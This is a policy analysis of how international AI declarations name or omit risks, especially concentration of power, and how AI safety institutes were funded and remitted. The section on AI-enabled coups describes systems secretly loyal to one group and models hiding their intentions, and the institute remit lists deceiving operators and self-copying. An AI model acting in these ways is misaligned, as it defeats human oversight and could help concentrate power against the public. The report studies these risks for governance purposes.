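Dependence on AI may have neither the specific date that an incident report needs nor the moment of serious failure that a catastrophe scenario needs. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy and companionship. In the short term, chatbots can reduce loneliness about as well as human contact does. The panel also warns that systems designed to keep people engaged can make them rely on AI too much. Each conversation may help a lonely person while the habit leaves that person with fewer friends. Nobody files a report about a gradual loss of friendships, whereas a death after a conversation with a chatbot can lead to a court case.

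Countries can become dependent in much the same way. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN guide to the panel's findings, describes developing countries that rely on technology they cannot build, inspect or adapt. It may be sensible for a country to buy a foreign system for its hospitals, and then others for its schools and tax offices. The harm comes when a supplier raises its prices or withdraws the service and the country has no alternative.

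The gradual handover of decisions to AI is another slow harm. British officials described it before the Bletchley summit, but the declaration does not mention it separately.

Power also tends to concentrate in small steps. On market power, the panel reports that one company has at least 80% of the world market at some stages of the AI supply chain, including AI chip design. On national advantage, it reports that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025 and 15% was in China. It also warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture", a concentration of political control. These figures don't show the point at which concentration became dangerous, possibly because there was no such point.

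Governments can still name harms from concentrated power. The Global Digital Compact refers to "existing concentrations" of market power, which treats the problem as a present one. The BRICS leaders wrote of the harm that artificial general intelligence could do "if concentrated" in a few hands, which treats it as a future one. Neither text describes the years in between, when governments would have the best chance of changing the outcome.

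Those years are also hard to study. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that researchers have "snapshots" of AI's effects on individuals and communities but not "the cumulative trajectory". For economic and social effects more generally, it recommends better national statistics and more access to developers' data. Governments could then follow changes in jobs, wages and company performance from year to year, without waiting for an incident.

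## Why is the concentration of power so rarely named as a risk?

Three of the ten declarations coded so far name the concentration of power as a risk: the Global Digital Compact, the BRICS statement, and the Paris statement, which does so in a phrase on market concentration. All three mentions concern market power or national advantage, and none of the ten declarations names political control.

A 2025 survey of 272 experts placed the concentration of power among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. Self-interest is probably part of the reason the declarations omit market power. It is a weaker explanation for their omission of political control, which researchers began to describe in detail only after governments had agreed on most of these texts.

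### How AI could concentrate market power

Training a leading AI model takes computing power that only a few organisations can afford, while serving one more customer costs far less. The company with the most customers can therefore spend the most on its next model. It also has better tools, because developers increasingly use their current models to build new ones. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls these economies of scale unprecedented.

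In its July 2026 report, the panel lists three steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML, in Europe, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in East Asia, makes the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs chips for AI. At three more steps (fast memory, cloud computing, and the sale of access to AI models through software connections), the three largest companies together reportedly have over 60%. Private companies also produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, so they make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

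A dominant supplier can charge more to its customers, including ordinary businesses that only want to use AI. Governments may lose revenue too. If production shifts from workers to AI systems that a few companies own, countries that depend on taxing wages will have less to tax.

### How a lead could become national advantage

The three near-monopolies are in three different parts of the world, so none gives one country control of the whole supply chain. An American company with unlimited money would still need ASML's machines and TSMC's factories.

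Installed computing power is much more lopsided. By the panel's count, the United States had 75% of the capacity in the largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. The gap in models is smaller. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast AI progress might do to society, describes how a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose group A's economy is twice as large as group B's because A is further along the same growth curve. If both economies double every eight years, A stays twice as large. But suppose growth speeds up, so that an economy's first doubling takes eight years, the next four and the next two, and A finishes its first doubling just as B begins. Six years later, A has doubled twice more and B has not yet doubled once,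 so A is more than four times as large as B. A leader could also use this period to claim unexploited resources, file patents on a huge scale, or shape international rules to its own advantage.

This argument depends on AI accelerating growth, which is far from certain. The forecasts in the UN panel's report range from less than 1% extra productivity over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output in a scenario of full automation. A country that supplies others with computing power could also gain an advantage more simply, by threatening to cut them off. The panel refers to the "coercive power" of doing so.

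### How AI could help someone take control of a state

Rulers need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might slowly lose influence as AI replaces them, describes two checks this places on rulers' power. First, a government cannot treat its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, individual officers can refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons weaken both checks. Protest also becomes less effective if a state can predict unrest and stop it early.

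These changes would help a government that is already in power. Research on AI-enabled coups deals with an unlawful seizure of power, which could come from inside or outside the government. The best-known work is by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. With sufficiently advanced AI, a small group might manage without them. Writers on the subject describe several ways this could happen:

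- A head of government could use AI systems that follow the leader's commands to run the army and other key functions of the state, as in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The leader would then no longer depend on people who could refuse.
- Someone could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person or group. A passage from the coup research in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) compares such systems to human spies, which pretend to serve the law while working for someone else. A few compromised systems might be enough, because an organisation could derive its entire AI workforce from them.
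- A company executive and a few trusted researchers could have unrestricted access to a new system before anyone else. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use unreleased models internally, members of such a group start using the system to gain power for themselves.

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind. The scenarios assume that governments hand over armed force or administration to AI without adequate safeguards, or that the plotters' AI is much better than their opponents'. Both assumptions could be wrong. But waiting for a real case would be risky, because a successful coup could remove the officials who would otherwise respond to it.

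### What happened to the word at the UN

The UN AI Advisory Body criticised concentration several times in its 2024 report. Besides the sentence on "power and wealth", the body wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI sector "cannot be justified". It also feared that only a few countries, companies and people would benefit from AI if digital divides grew.

Diplomats negotiated the Global Digital Compact that same year. Its zero draft, which the United Nations published on 1 April, does not contain the word "concentration". Its closest statement is that access to data, and the benefits from it, are "unequally distributed".

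In an article on the zero draft published on 24 April, the South Centre (2024), an organisation of developing countries, argued that the Compact should "address the concentration of power in the digital economy". Three weeks later, the United Nations' first revision used the word "concentration" twice, in the plural and both times outside the section on AI. It appeared in the sentence in the Compact's principles on tackling concentrations of technological capacity and market power, and in a paragraph on data that referred to "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it".

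In its *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024), the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, welcomed the change. Its members may have helped bring the change about, but the drafts do not show who asked for it.

The sentence on market power remained in the June and July drafts and in the text that the United Nations adopted in September. The July draft also added a call to "promote fair competition". Negotiation among all UN members therefore added the harm of market power to the text, as it added harms to jobs and the environment.

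Although states recognise in the principle's first sentence that they need to tackle concentrations of market power, in the next they promise only to try to distribute the benefits of digital cooperation fairly. The July draft then lists ten commitments on the digital economy, none of which is about a dominant company. The closest is a promise of an environment in which small businesses can "access and compete".

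In 2026 the UN's scientific panel went further than the diplomats had. Its executive summary warns that concentrating AI capabilities in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". The panel's section on concentration, though, has only two sentences on political power. They cover incentives to collect data, effects on democracy and human rights, weak accountability, and the possibility that companies gain too much influence over their regulators, but not how anyone would take over a government.

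### How concentration becomes a question of access

Both UN expert groups respond to concentration mainly by proposing to give more countries access to AI. The advisory body noted that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. It proposed shared resources that would "put a floor under the AI divide". The scientific panel's suggestions include local data centres, training, cheaper access to models and a global fund. These measures would let the leading companies keep their position and might bring them more customers. The panel lists "new markets for suppliers" among the advantages.

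McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects that spreading AI and reducing concentration are different goals. McNeil argues that the UN sees the problem as countries' exclusion from the AI economy, but that joining it may make them more dependent on the companies that dominate it. For example, a country whose data centre is built by a domestic firm could still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, and OpenAI's models. A global fund could also increase this dependence if technology companies contributed computing time and models to it.

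McNeil also writes that concerns about concentration were "largely absent" from the adopted Compact. That is a fair description of what states promised to do, but the Compact's principles do name market power.

There is still a good case for widening access. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, which breaking up an American technology company would not have done. The panel also expects that countries with better access to computing power will be less vulnerable to a supplier that threatens to withdraw it. A country whose engineers run and test AI systems will find those systems easier to regulate. McNeil accepts that the UN cannot pass binding resolutions to redistribute control over AI, so helping with access may be one of the few practical things it can do.

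Open-weight models reduce a country's dependence more than rented ones do, but they are somewhat less safe. A country that rents a company's model can lose it whenever the company or the company's home government decides. A country can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, which keeps sensitive data at home and prevents the developer from cutting off access. However, the developer can then do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

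Wider access to AI does little to limit political control, because a government that wants to track its opponents can benefit from it as much as a hospital can.

### What 272 experts thought of the risk

The best evidence on how seriously experts take the concentration of power is a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

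The experts assessed the harm that the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy could cause over the following five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes extra measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

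| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 10% or less |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. Mitigations cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) by more than half. They reduced the chance of one from power centralization much less, and it was one of only five risks that stayed above 10%. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

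Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization was on 23.5% of their lists, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%, and the severity scale behind it combines very different harms. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as "authoritarian lock-in". An expert who expected monopoly prices to cost customers more than $100 billion could give the same answer as one who expected a permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also has no category for a loss of $50 billion, which is too large for "severe" and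 too small for "catastrophic".

The MIT category also includes the unfair distribution of benefits, so 18% is not the experts' estimate of the chance of a coup, or of concentration of power in any one of the three senses.

The experts may also have been too pessimistic. People who agree to take a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than others, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts also had no past cases of AI centralizing power to guide them, and they disagreed about the chance of catastrophe more for this risk than for most others.

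These biases affect the other risks as well, so the comparison between risks is more useful than the exact percentage, though it is imperfect because different experts rated different risks. These experts rated power centralization about the same as weapons and cyberattacks, and the OECD's futures group had already made it a priority. Governments named weapons or cyberattacks in several declarations that don't name power centralization, so expert opinion is unlikely to explain the omission.

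### The countries and companies that a rule would constrain

The concentration of power may be rarely named because the governments and companies with the most power helped write the texts. The ten declarations fit this explanation fairly well. The United States accepted eight of them, and of those only the Compact names the concentration of power, in a sentence about the digital economy as a whole. The other two, from Paris and BRICS, both name it. Companies also had influence, since the G7 copied five of the seven risks in the Hiroshima Code from commitments that AI companies had already accepted, and those commitments do not mention market power.

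But two texts are very few. Britain accepted the same eight as the United States, though it has much less AI computing power. The reported American objections to the Paris statement were about other subjects, such as multilateralism and the environment. China has the second-largest share of computing power and accepted all three texts that name the concentration of power. The United States also accepted the Compact's sentence on market power, though it had objected to much of the zero draft. No available draft shows a government or company removing such a sentence.

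Self-interest also gives most countries a reason to name the concentration of power as a risk. At the UN, governments without advanced AI far outnumber those with it, and they have little to lose by calling national advantage a danger. They have preferred to ask for access, which the leading countries can grant without giving up their lead. Self-interest therefore explains the omission more convincingly for the G7 than for the UN.

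### The limits of testing a model

Another explanation is that governments have built much of their AI safety work around testing models, and these tests cannot detect market power. Saeri and colleagues similarly conclude that technical safeguards in a model cannot change the causes of power centralization. They attribute its persistence to economies of scale, the advantages of access to the best models, and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other.

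This helps explain the Hiroshima Code, which tells developers what to test for, and perhaps the Seoul statement, which is largely about the capabilities of advanced models, but not the UN resolutions or the OECD Principles. Governments named job losses and unequal access in several texts without having a model test that would detect them. Concentration can also be measured without testing models, as the panel's figures on market shares and computing power show.

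Political control is partly a matter for testing. If someone has made a model secretly loyal to one person, testers could look for that loyalty in the model. They might well miss it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that there are no reliable ways to detect when a model is hiding its intentions. But governments named loss of control as a risk at Bletchley and in Seoul despite much the same difficulty.

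### What competition law already covers

Drafters may also think that competition law already deals with market power. Many countries have competition authorities that can block a merger or punish a company for abusing a dominant position, and a declaration on AI would add little where such law works. Both General Assembly resolutions of 2024 encourage competition, which suggests that diplomats saw competition policy as the relevant one.

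Governments do not apply this reasoning consistently. Most countries ban discrimination and many have privacy laws, yet declarations repeatedly name discrimination and privacy violations as harms. Before the Bletchley summit, British officials left bias and automation to other forums, but not market power.

Competition law also leaves large gaps. It generally allows a company to become dominant by making a better product. A small country's competition authority is poorly placed to break up a foreign company, and may hesitate to punish one that the country's hospitals and banks depend on. Competition law mostly doesn't cover national advantage or a leader who uses AI to stay in office. Its existence could therefore explain a decision to leave out market power, but not the absence of the other two senses of concentrated power.

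### Whose power is the danger?

Governments also disagree about who has too much power. Chinese officials have complained about technological barriers, Kratsios about centralised management of AI in the name of safety, the BRICS leaders about dependence on a few actors, and President Lula about millionaires.

A measure that one government sees as protection may look to another like an attempt to gain power. A reader's comment on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* describes how the same could happen within a country. In what the commenter calls a "cynical world", leaders who fear a coup would put allies in charge of AI companies so that anyone who seized power would be on their side. The commenter does not fully endorse this view, but a delegate could raise the same worry about almost any proposal for stronger state control of AI.

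Governments that disagree about whose power is dangerous can usually still agree on a text by choosing vague words. The Compact refers to "existing concentrations" without saying who holds the power. At Bletchley, governments with very different views of AI accepted the phrase "issues of control". If this disagreement were the only obstacle, more texts would include a vague sentence about the concentration of power.

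Political control is harder to describe vaguely than other risks, because almost any wording could apply to the governments that sign the declaration. A leader who uses AI to watch opponents and control the army will not want to call that a risk. Elected governments may be cautious too, because their own police and armed forces use AI.

Unlawful seizures of power from outside the government should be easier to agree on. Governments of every political system have a strong interest in preventing them, and the African Union already suspends members after coups. Governments could sign a sentence about private groups or army officers using AI to overthrow a government without accusing any signatory. Eight of the ten declarations predate the main research on AI-enabled coups, which came out in 2025. Perhaps no delegation has ever proposed such a sentence, which would be a simpler reason for its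 absence than any of the four explanations.

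## Did money and institutions follow the risks that were named?

Governments put money into misuse and loss of control, the two frontier risks that the Bletchley Declaration stressed. But the British government had committed its first £100 million six months before the declaration, and the American government created its AI safety institute to carry out a presidential order. Declarations led more clearly to two smaller measures, a network of testing bodies and a questionnaire for companies.

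A result here means a budget, a staffed body, or a mandate that names the risk. A later declaration that repeats the same words does not count, nor does general spending on AI. For example, a government that buys a supercomputer for its universities has not funded research on loss of control, even if someone uses it for that.

### The British institute

The UK published its plan for an AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it four areas to test:

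- "dual-use" capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, weapons or large disinformation campaigns
- effects on society, including bias, privacy harms and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards built into AI systems
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or self-copying

The remit was therefore broader than the declaration's passage on frontier AI. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also promised work on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

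In the plan's foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". None of the four areas covers this risk, so the institute's testing did not include it.

Almost eight months after its team began work as a government taskforce, the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers. It now has more than 100 and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, then Britain's science and technology department. DSIT's spending plans gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, half the total planned for those four years.

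On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A ministerial statement to Parliament described the institute's focus as "serious AI risks with security implications", and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. A new team was to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. AI Now, an American research institute, criticised the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, although such systems have security weaknesses of their own.

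The AI Security Institute still works on loss of control, despite its new name. Three of the seven research areas it lists as examples (alignment, control and autonomy) deal with AI systems that do not behave as people intend. The list leaves out bias and privacy, and covers disinformation only in part, through research on how AI might influence people's views.

In July 2026 the UK government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. Its *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the powers for dealing with disinformation to the culture department instead.

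### The American institute

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, as part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Its planned work included testing models, authenticating AI-generated content, reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

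The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center was renamed again in 2026 to suit the president's preferred term for AI and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

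NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current remit. Staff are to focus national security testing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The remit no longer covers discrimination or privacy, and it does not mention loss of control.

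The centre could once cite the word "demonstrable" as a reason to set loss of control aside, but that reason is weaker since the 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents. Republican congressman Jay Obernolte told FedScoop that the incident underscored the urgency of the centre's work.

The centre has little money for it. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 budget year, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to a letter from Members of the US House (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's total for the year nearer $15 million by including part of a loan from a government technology fund. It estimated that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because he could not yet tell how much the centre would need. His bill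 to establish the centre in law passed the House Science Committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The US centre for AI safety has had difficulties besides funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that a new director lost the job within days in April, the next lasted a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings that the industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

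It has also reportedly stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that officials had ordered it to stop releasing its test results on frontier models. However, the NIST page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released ten days before that letter, so the halt may have come later than the reports suggest or may not have covered every model. A body that tests models for biological weapons risks still counts as an institutional response to a named risk if it keeps its results secret, but other governments can learn much less from it.

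### The network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Brazil, which all signed the Bletchley Declaration, are not members.

In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British institute, the American one and the network all dropped "safety" from their names within a ten-month period. Its members kept meeting, and after a later session in Seoul they published a guide to good practice in testing,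 according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

| | UK institute | US institute | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or launched | 26 October 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 21 November 2024 |
| Yearly budget | £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million planned from 2026/27, before the extra £120 million | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | No known budget of its own |
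| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small; no reliable count | Drawn from ten members |
| Risks at the start | Misuse, loss of control, bias, privacy, disinformation | Safety of advanced models, discrimination, privacy, fake content | AI safety in general |
| Risks now | Misuse, loss of control, influence on people's views | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, foreign systems | None in particular; methods of testing |

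Cyberattack and weapons are the only harms that both institutes clearly kept on their agendas. Security agencies routinely deal with both, which may have done more to keep them there than any declaration did.

### The International AI Safety Report

Countries at Bletchley agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The British institute provides part of its secretariat. The report summarises existing research and does not recommend policies.

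The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. Both sort risks into the same three groups, but the second lists eight risks, down from thirteen.

| Group | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
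| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs; the research gap between countries; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

Six risks no longer had their own sections, and a new section covered human autonomy. All four malicious-use risks kept their sections. The largest cuts were in the systemic group, which had included market concentration, the environment and copyright.

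In the foreword, Bengio explained that after extensive consultation the report had narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He thought careful analysis was especially valuable there because so much was uncertain. He also wanted the report to complement the UN's scientific panel, which was to cover more ground. To explain its focus, the report quoted the Bletchley Declaration's line that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier, and noted that the signatories had recognised broader effects separately. This distinction, which diplomats had accepted in 2023, helped to justify dropping subjects from the report more than two years later.

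The explanation fits some of the missing subjects better than others. Bias and privacy problems are common in older and simpler systems, so another body can reasonably deal with them. The explanation fits market concentration less well, because concentration comes largely from the enormous cost of building the most advanced models. The environmental effects of AI also grow with the computing power developers use. The section on jobs remained, although the Bletchley signatories had not listed employment among the frontier risks.

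A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the 2025 edition had covered, but does not mention market concentration. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, wrote in his foreword that the new edition reviews effects on the "concentration of power", but none of its risk sections is about that. The writers had the expertise to cover it, since they included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote some of the main research on AI-enabled coups. Nothing suggests that a government asked for the cut, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

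The UN panel's July 2026 report covered the environment and market concentration, so those subjects still reached governments. By then, the Bletchley report also had a less shared audience among governments. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated experts to advise on its 2026 edition, but the United States is not among those listed.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

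In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to design a way to monitor whether companies follow the Hiroshima Code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with companies and launched it on 7 February 2025.

The OECD's reporting system for the G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct has seven sections. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists their subjects as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. The risk identification section covers the Code's seven risks for testing. Organisations describe their practices in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers without endorsing or certifying them.

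Nineteen organisations submitted reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, counted 24 by late 2025, but that figure may be unreliable, because the same page dates the G7's endorsement of the Code to 2030. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) released a simpler version, meant partly for small companies, with separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it.

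The organisations that pledged to report to the OECD include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google reported in the first round but are not among those that pledged, though they could still report again. The OECD will not necessarily learn more about weapons or self-copying models as the number of reports grows, because a school will have little to report about either.

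When the OECD analysed the first reports in September 2025, it found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including attacking their own systems and using AI tools to help with testing, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. Participants also reported several internal benefits from taking part, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

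Both findings rely on what organisations chose to write about themselves. A company with a large policy department could produce an impressive report about ordinary safeguards, and a careful company that never volunteered would not appear. To learn whether the framework reduces a risk, researchers would have to compare what companies did before and after they began reporting, preferably with evidence from outside the companies.

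### Which came first?

A declaration must come before any result it causes, but coming first doesn't prove that it caused the result. Governments might have acted anyway, or one earlier event might have led to both the declaration and the result.

| Outcome | First step | Relevant declaration | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £100 million in April 2023; safety focus in June | Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | The declaration came later, and they probably shared a cause |
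| US institute | Executive order, 30 October 2023 | Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | The declaration came later; a shared cause is plausible |
| Network | Launch in November 2024 | Seoul statement of intent, May 2024 | The declaration came first |
| International AI Safety Report | Commission announced by 2 November 2023 | Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | A shared cause, the summit itself |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 request to the OECD in 2024 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | The declaration came first |

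The British case is the most complicated, because the purpose of the money changed. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, of 24 April 2023, presented the sum mainly as an investment in growth. The new taskforce would spend it on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. In the announcement, safety mattered largely because people would not adopt systems they didn't trust. It does not mention weapons, misuse or loss of control, so at that point the money was general spending on AI and not yet a response to the named risks.

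By 18 June the emphasis had changed. When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research before the coming summit as a key focus for the next few months. AI companies had also promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

In between, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting, where Sunak recalls the executives saying that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. The summit announcement followed in June, so the meeting may have prompted both the change in the taskforce and the summit. It did not prompt the original £100 million, which the government had already announced. Sunak was also recalling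 the meeting three years later. The public letter on extinction risk appeared at about the same time as the meeting, so their effects are hard to separate.

The money may also have influenced the declaration. When British officials chose misuse and loss of control as the summit's risks in September, the government was already paying a taskforce to study AI safety. A declaration that stressed those risks would make the taskforce's work look more important and might make other countries want to share it. At least one member of the taskforce, Paul Christiano, reviewed the government's discussion paper on frontier risks. It is plausible that the funding affected the text, but there is no record of anyone on the taskforce proposing a sentence for the declaration.

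Sunak announced the institute on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*), six days before the declaration came out. Negotiators had hoped to finish the text by 25 October, so he probably knew roughly what it would contain. The institute therefore looks like part of one plan for the summit week rather than a British response to an international agreement.

The American institute depended even less on the declaration. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes the institute as a way to support the Commerce Department's duties under President Biden's executive order. American officials issued that order and negotiated the declaration in the same weeks, and both followed voluntary commitments from the same companies, so the two texts could easily share a cause.

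The network can be traced more clearly to an earlier text. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) affirmed a statement of intent on cooperation from the Seoul summit six months earlier. But several of the governments that signed in Seoul already had institutes or were setting them up, and those institutes would probably have cooperated in some form anyway. The reporting framework is the strongest case, because companies would have had nothing to report on without the Code.

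A declaration could still protect an institution it did not create, but the American case suggests that this protection is weak. In 2023 the British government promised to fund its institute for the rest of the decade only if the money was still needed, and a later government might have hesitated to close a body so closely tied to an international summit. The United States signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, yet its centre has about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Each country's politics explain that gap better than the declarations both signed.

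British spending in 2026 also went partly to risks that the New Delhi declaration had not named. The UK endorsed the declaration in February. Eight months later, besides the extra money for the institute, HM Treasury announced £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cybersecurity programmes. It also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The declaration had not named biological weapons or job losses as dangers.

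## Have the omitted risks found money or institutions elsewhere?

Several have, mostly because an institution for the subject already existed. Competition authorities deal with AI companies' market power, weapons talks cover military AI, and long-standing UN agencies work on jobs and the environment. Political control, the use of AI to take or keep power over a state, has no such institution. The known funding for work on this risk consists of small grants from a few private donors.

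As with the named risks, the test is whether an omitted risk has a budget, a staffed body, or a mandate that names it. For the concentration of power, the test also separates money that *limits concentration* from money that *widens access*. Money limits concentration if it goes towards making the most powerful actors weaker or easier to hold to account, as suing a dominant chip designer would. It widens access if it helps other people use AI without reducing the leaders' power or making them more accountable, as giving free computing time to universities in Ghana would.

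### Private grants

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, made an early attempt to fund work on the subject with a call titled *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. It offered up to $4 million, chose 13 projects and has since allocated the money. The average grant was at most about $308,000.

The call and the projects both cover market power and political control. The Institute for Security and Technology is working with the Institute for Law & AI on when American agencies should consider national security in antitrust cases about AI, since a company facing such a case could argue that weakening it would help China. Another grantee, OpenMined, is building a test system in which data owners keep control of their data and earn a fee each time an AI company queries it.

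On political control, one team is developing an index of how AI helps rulers concentrate power, including in mature democracies. Another is reviewing laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance. Formation Research, a small research group, is trying to forecast how likely a power structure is to become permanent. Two newsrooms, CalMatters and The Markup, are tracking AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying.

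Under one grant, the Center for AI Safety is to commission research on safeguards that people cannot easily remove from a model after downloading it. The grant addresses a problem delegates had discussed at Bletchley, which is that restricting open models would reduce misuse but strengthen the largest developers. If the safeguards worked, governments could accept open models with less fear of misuse.

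The Future of Life Institute told applicants that it would probably not fund projects that equate "democratization" with making AI widely available. It also doubted that open-source models would solve the problem, because today's largest technology companies grew powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives.

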